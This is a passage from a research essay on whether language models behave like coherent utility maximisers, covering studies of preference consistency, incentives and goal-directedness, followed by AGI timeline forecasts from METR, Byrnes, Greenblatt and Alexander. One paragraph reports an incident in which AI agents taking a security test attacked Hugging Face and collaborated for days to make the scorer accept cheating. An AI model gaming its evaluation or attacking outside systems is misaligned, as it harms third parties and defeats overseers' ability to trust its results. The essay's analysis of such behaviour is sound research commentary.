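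More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. For the choices between questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circles was −0.67. But a bias towards the first option produces more circles, and several of the weaker models had this bias. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider preferences that depend on position incoherent anyway. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' view that such answers express indifference.

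*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. It first repeated the utility measurements from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, with outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted functions predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, so the measurements replicated well.

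The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which was within the margin of error of 50 per cent.

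The models could write better, since their entries won 77 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to make an effort. The sponsor also affected their writing, as entries written to fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. A maximiser that believed the promise and cared about the promised outcomes should have tried harder for the better one. A model might have doubted the promise, or had a strong habit of doing each task equally well for anyone. In the second case, the habit rather than the measured utilities controlled its behaviour.

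Utilities may matter more in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

### Ability and goal-directedness

Another approach is to give a model a goal and measure how hard it pursues it. A model that pursues a goal hard can still fail because it lacks the ability, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. If tests of the separate steps imply that a model could complete a task 60 per cent of the time, but it does so only 45 per cent of the time, it is using three-quarters of its ability.

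*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests an agent's ability, then changes the grid it has to cross without changing the task's difficulty. An agent pursuing the goal should do equally well on each version, while one that has learned a particular route may not. The paper also examines the agent's internal representations, as the Sokoban researchers did.

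In these tests, researchers give the agent a goal. The results can show whether it pursues that goal competently, but not what it would pursue without an assigned goal, or whether all its goals can be compared on a single scale.

Wang and colleagues came closer to answering the first of these questions by giving models free time with a web browser and a computer they could program. More capable models took more actions and covered more topics. Some drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The sessions lasted at most ten turns, so they provide no evidence about aims that take days to achieve.

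### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the way that an agent with the wrong goal would. Such an agent should miss its target in the same direction every time. The study divides errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

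They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For each question they usually collected at least 30 answers and used a version of the formula suited to the task.

Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often. Allowing models more reasoning, however, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

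Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but size had a mixed effect on how random those errors were. On easy questions the remaining errors became more systematic as size increased, while on the hardest ones they became more random or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

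Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

The measure is a proportion, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, incoherence doubles from 33 to 67 per cent, although the agent has become better at pursuing its goal.

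A wrong answer to a science question also usually reflects ignorance rather than a different goal. A perfect expected-utility maximiser that didn't know the answer could guess differently each time. This objection applies fully to software repairs. It is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, where the leading models could give a probability for each option, because an uncertain but consistent model could have given the same probabilities every time. Within a single question, the model may also have reasoned longest in the attempts where it was already struggling, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the randomness.

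The study's most serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the training objective in its tasks was close to what people wanted. When developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more reliably, and systematic error could come to dominate. The study doesn't test this case, which Byrnes and Yudkowsky worry about most.

A real incident in July 2026 looks more like this case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents taking a security test came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same name that the agents worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. This suggests they persistently pursued a high score, but it isn't evidence of a wider aim or of a single utility function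 behind all their choices.

### Which predictions the tests can tell apart

Greater consistency in larger models doesn't favour either view, because better knowledge can produce it. A model with better knowledge of American cities will give fewer circular answers when comparing their populations, without having any preference for large cities. Similarly, a system of learned parts with a good model of human opinion will always rank saving a child above receiving a kayak.

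The trend also doesn't show that pressure to avoid losses made the models consistent. Models probably lost nothing in training by having circular preferences between kayaks and parrots. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities of different models become more alike because their pretraining data overlaps, and the same data could explain some of the consistency. A direct test of the money-pump argument would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, both on choices where inconsistency had reduced its reward and on choices where it had not. None of these studies did this, and Wang and colleagues had no access to the pretrained versions of their models.

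The views differ on whether preferences carry over from one situation to another. An agent with one utility function over outcomes should make the same trade-offs in a questionnaire and a school essay, and should work harder when more is at stake. Shard theory, like any account in which habits and learned values depend on the situation, gives no reason to expect either. The results so far on trade-offs and effort favour these situation-dependent accounts, but the broad ranking of outcomes stays much the same in every setting tested.

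These results come mostly from short tasks in which the model had little to gain, whereas the agents in the July incident had several days to pursue a score. They could have behaved as they did either because they were explicitly maximising the score or because they had been trained with reward to chase scores. To tell which, researchers would have to change what counts as success partway through a long task, as the experimenter did with the rat's cheese, and see whether the agent changes its plan at once or only after further training.

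## How soon each view expects powerful agents

The money-pump argument is about how agents will behave once they are capable, so someone who accepts every step of it could expect such agents in 2028 or in 2100. Beliefs about design do affect forecasts, because different designs face different obstacles. If language models can become powerful agents, the obstacles are mostly computing power, training data and engineering, and forecasters can extrapolate from measured trends. If powerful agents need a new learning method, someone has to discover it first, and forecasters can't predict when that will happen by extrapolating a trend.

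Design also affects how quickly AI would advance after the discovery. Byrnes thinks the discovery could be decades away, but that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost everything) would follow within two years of the first impressive results.

### Extrapolating from language models

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

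The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Going from 16 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes about seven doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, or in 2030 if each took seven, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the horizon would be about 1,000 hours on the four-month trend.

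Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, says Amodei thinks this is perhaps two years away and probably less than five.

A 50 per cent success rate is low for an agent that works alone. If a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, it will complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks but only about one in 1,000 tasks that take 160 hours. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues that models do have a roughly fixed error rate like this, which falls only when developers train a new model, whereas people seem able to reduce their errors as they work. The commenter also suspects that test results look better than real-world performance because most test tasks don't require the model to keep track of much over a long period.

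Longer tasks also aren't necessarily more novel. A model could complete a 2,000-hour software project by combining thousands of familiar steps, which would be very valuable but wouldn't show that it could found a new science. The trend is good evidence that language models will do more and more of the work people already know how to do, but weaker evidence that they will do everything people can.

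### Byrnes: probably 5 to 25 years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Byrnes guesses that the new method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly between 2030 and 2050. He repeated the range in 2026, and both times he added that it could be sooner or later. To meet his standard for general intelligence, an AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do this, because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitation, as he argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*.

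He gives reasons against both shorter and longer estimates, which support a wide range but don't determine its exact ends. Language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train many new experts. A brain-like method might need neither, so he doesn't rule out superintelligence by 2030. But important ideas can take a long time to find even when they are simple in hindsight, and given the current state of research, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years.

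Byrnes is more confident that the method exists, because the brain uses it. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and the cortex repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times, so he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Human brains have changed little since people lived on the savannah, yet people have since learned to farm, write software and fly to the Moon. An AI with the same kind of algorithm could learn industrial design or control an unfamiliar robot without engineers adapting it to each job.

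### One graphics card

Byrnes estimates that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects the training to take less than a thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Nvidia's H100, a chip made for data centres, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. Ten H100s running at full speed would do 2 × 10^22 operations in about 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. He thinks training on a single gaming card might take many months.

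If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments couldn't prevent it by monitoring large data centres. But his estimate depends largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. Another commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, so by either estimate money wouldn't be a serious obstacle to training a system as efficient as the brain. It is harder to estimate how efficient the first versions would be.

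### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, that is 15 people working for two years. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

Byrnes's main reason, apart from the simple core, is that a brain-like system couldn't become useful early by imitating people, the way a language model does. It would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. It would look worse than a language model until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. He thinks its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by then. They could make it superhuman by giving it more neurons, running it faster and letting many copies share what they learned. If they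 got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

The whole process might take up to two years, or almost no time if a single training run completed it. The AI wouldn't have to improve its own design, although Byrnes thinks that could speed up the process further.

Greenblatt gave the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects weaker versions of the new method to come first and developers to combine them with language models and imitation, which would make progress more gradual. He also doubts that a simple idea has to be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers took many years to develop them.

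Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how much more computation an AI needs to go from skilled human performance to strongly superhuman performance. He measures skill in standard deviations from the average player. A skilled player might be 2 above the average, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, so he estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to gain the 5.5 between those levels. For AI that is catching up with the best people more generally, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 5.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

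Greenblatt expects the first human-level systems to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Developers would then need a large cluster just to match people, and would have to build more chips or improve the algorithm to go much further. If a human-level system needed only one gaming card, by contrast, a large company could find 40,000 times as much computing power in its existing data centres. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

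Byrnes replies that imitation might hold a brain-like system back. Someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard would probably understand less, because they wouldn't stop to ask what it meant. He adds that a hybrid no better than a language model wouldn't count against his estimate, since his 30 person-years begin only when the new method does something language models can't. This makes his estimate easier to satisfy as language models improve, because a new method has to be closer to superintelligence before the 30 person-years begin.

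Another commenter points out that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful. There could be 20 separate innovations, and researchers might get stuck after finding half. Byrnes answers that a system with half of them wouldn't yet impress anyone. A third commenter compares the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone copying it piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

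The brain is strong evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find it all at once or that their first version will be efficient. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on these last two claims, so it is less secure than Byrnes's claim that a better method is possible.

Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against this scenario, because people who expect gradual progress predicted that investment and Yudkowsky's older picture didn't. He considers the evidence modest, at about two to one, so someone who was 90 per cent confident in the scenario should still be about 82 per cent confident.

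He also disagrees with Byrnes about what form general AI will take. If it arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that it will essentially be a scaled-up language model with reinforcement learning. But he says his expectation of a slower transition, lasting from six months to a few years, doesn't depend much on this.

### What Byrnes has said since

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that the core learning algorithm behind language models has improved less than people think. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He is responding to people who expect a slow transition, who often assume that any new method will need thousands of person-years of small improvements, as language models seem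 to have done.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests that the 600-fold reduction could be the product of cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), software tuned to the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). A brain-like method wouldn't rely on curated training data, so he expects most of this slow work to be unnecessary.

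He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy is weak evidence. His figure also leaves out reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and other changes that he can't easily express as gains in efficiency. Those changes turned text predictors into agents, and researchers took years to find them. The history of language models therefore supports a gradual transition more strongly than the factor of 10 suggests.

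In his interview with Shapira, also from early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would "plateau". He compared them to chess engines, which haven't plateaued because they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will always lack certain important abilities, however much they improve at other things. He conceded that, if forced to guess, he would have underestimated what they can do. He still expects the next method to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

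The new wording is more accurate but harder to test, because it is compatible with almost any improvement on a benchmark. Byrnes also suggested more specific tests. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and published none of it, he would use it better than a language model could. He also expects that a language model would be bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot after a month of practice without any reinforcement learning.

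Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new method only in the way other software tools do. But the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, many with Lean proofs, suggest that a model can also produce new results. Checking a proof in Lean is easier than judging a new learning algorithm, but researchers can at least test an algorithm by running it, which Byrnes expects to be cheap. Language models could therefore speed up the discovery of the method he is worried about, even if they can't become powerful agents themselves.

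### Several discoveries or one

LeCun and Sutton also think powerful agents need something other than today's language models, though they favour different replacements. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version of this view that implies later dates. It lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. According to the post, general AI will take as long as solving all six, which is hard to predict.

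LeCun's design addresses hierarchical planning and learning from video, and Sutton's OaK addresses continual learning. If the six problems are independent, solving them all could take a long time. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of being solved within 20 years, the chance of solving all six in that time would be only 53 per cent. But the brain handles all six, and if Byrnes is right that it has a simple core, one discovery could solve several at once. People who agree about what language models lack can therefore still expect powerful agents at very different times.

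The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. This is hard to accept for reliability, because a model can't complete half of a set of 12-hour tasks unless it makes far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did.

### Alexander: a new paradigm may come soon

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that needing a new method is no reason to relax. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more for an advance of the same size, with a one in four chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait 16 years, with a one in four chance of five or less.

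These figures follow from the assumption that we are at a random point between two advances. If t years have passed since the last one, then

chance of the next one within r years = r / (t + r)

With t = 9 and r = 3, this gives 3/12, or one in four. With r = 9, it gives one in two. The formula also has a long tail that Alexander mentions but doesn't spell out:

| Size of advance | One in four chance by | Even chance by | Three in four chance by |
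|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

The formula gives a one in four chance that an advance as big as the transformer will come by 2029, which is a good reason to prepare now, and an equal chance that it won't come until after 2053. This supports Alexander's claim that we can't dismiss the danger as distant, but it doesn't show that needing a new method makes little difference to the date. The formula gives Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050 a probability of only about 42 per cent, with 31 per cent before it and 27 per cent after.

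Past advances on Alexander's list can't do much to test the rule, because its predictions are so spread out. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network), it would have predicted nine more years until the next big advance. Deep learning came 34 years later, but under the rule, a wait that long had a 21 per cent chance. In 2016, the rule would have predicted another six years, and the transformer came the next year.

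A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on how large an advance one assumes is missing. Alexander's list also includes models that reason step by step, which he dates to 2024. If general AI needs only another advance of that size, the expected wait is two years. If it needs something as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the wait is about 70 years. Alexander thinks such a fundamental advance is unlikely to be needed, because the brain is itself a neural network. The next advance also may not lead to general AI. If only half of the advances as big as the transformer would do so, the chance of reaching general AI within three years falls from one in four to about one in eight.

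The wait could also be shorter. Alexander points out that the number of researchers has grown extremely fast, although the easiest discoveries may be gone. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017, and progress depends on total effort rather than time, researchers would do as much work in the next 2.7 years as in the previous nine, and the expected wait would shrink accordingly. He also notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mainly because companies had to build up their computing power, which they now have.

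Alexander adds that if language models stop improving, AI companies will need only a few months to try the alternatives they already know. This assumes that one of the alternatives works and that the companies can recognise it. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that they can. He compares language models to aeroplanes and the next method to a rocket. A heat shield doesn't improve an aeroplane, so engineers who tested it on one would reject it. A company that judges ideas by whether they improve its language models could similarly overlook an essential part of the next method.

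### Comparing the forecasts

| View | Expected design | Date or range | Main evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-pump argument | Any design, as long as it behaves like a maximiser | None | Theorems about consistent preferences | Very capable agents that keep accepting sure losses |
| Language models will get there | Language model with much more reinforcement learning | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 | Growth in the length of tasks models complete | Models that keep failing at projects lasting months |
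| Greenblatt | Probably a language model, if before 2035 | Transition of six months to a few years | Past AI progress and the need for computing power | A small team reaching superintelligence within weeks |
| Byrnes | Brain-like reinforcement learning and planning | Probably 2030 to 2050, then at most two years | The human brain | A language model founding and running a large company alone, or a brain-like system that stays near human level for years |
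| Alexander | Possibly a new method based on neural networks | Even chance of a new paradigm by about 2035, one in four by 2029 | Gaps between past advances | Decades without a comparable advance, despite more researchers |
| Several problems remain | New methods for planning, continual learning and other abilities | Hard to predict | What language models still do badly | Language models acquiring these abilities through more training |

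We can't tell from the dates which design is right, because they overlap too much. A powerful agent in 2032 would fit almost every row, and we would have to look at how it had learned. A failure to produce one could be more informative. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects the rapid growth in computing power to slow between 2030 and 2032, at about the time developers run out of easily available training data. If language models haven't automated AI research by then, the commenter would take this as strong evidence that a new method is necessary. If OpenAI misses its 2028 target by a year or two, that will be much weaker evidence.
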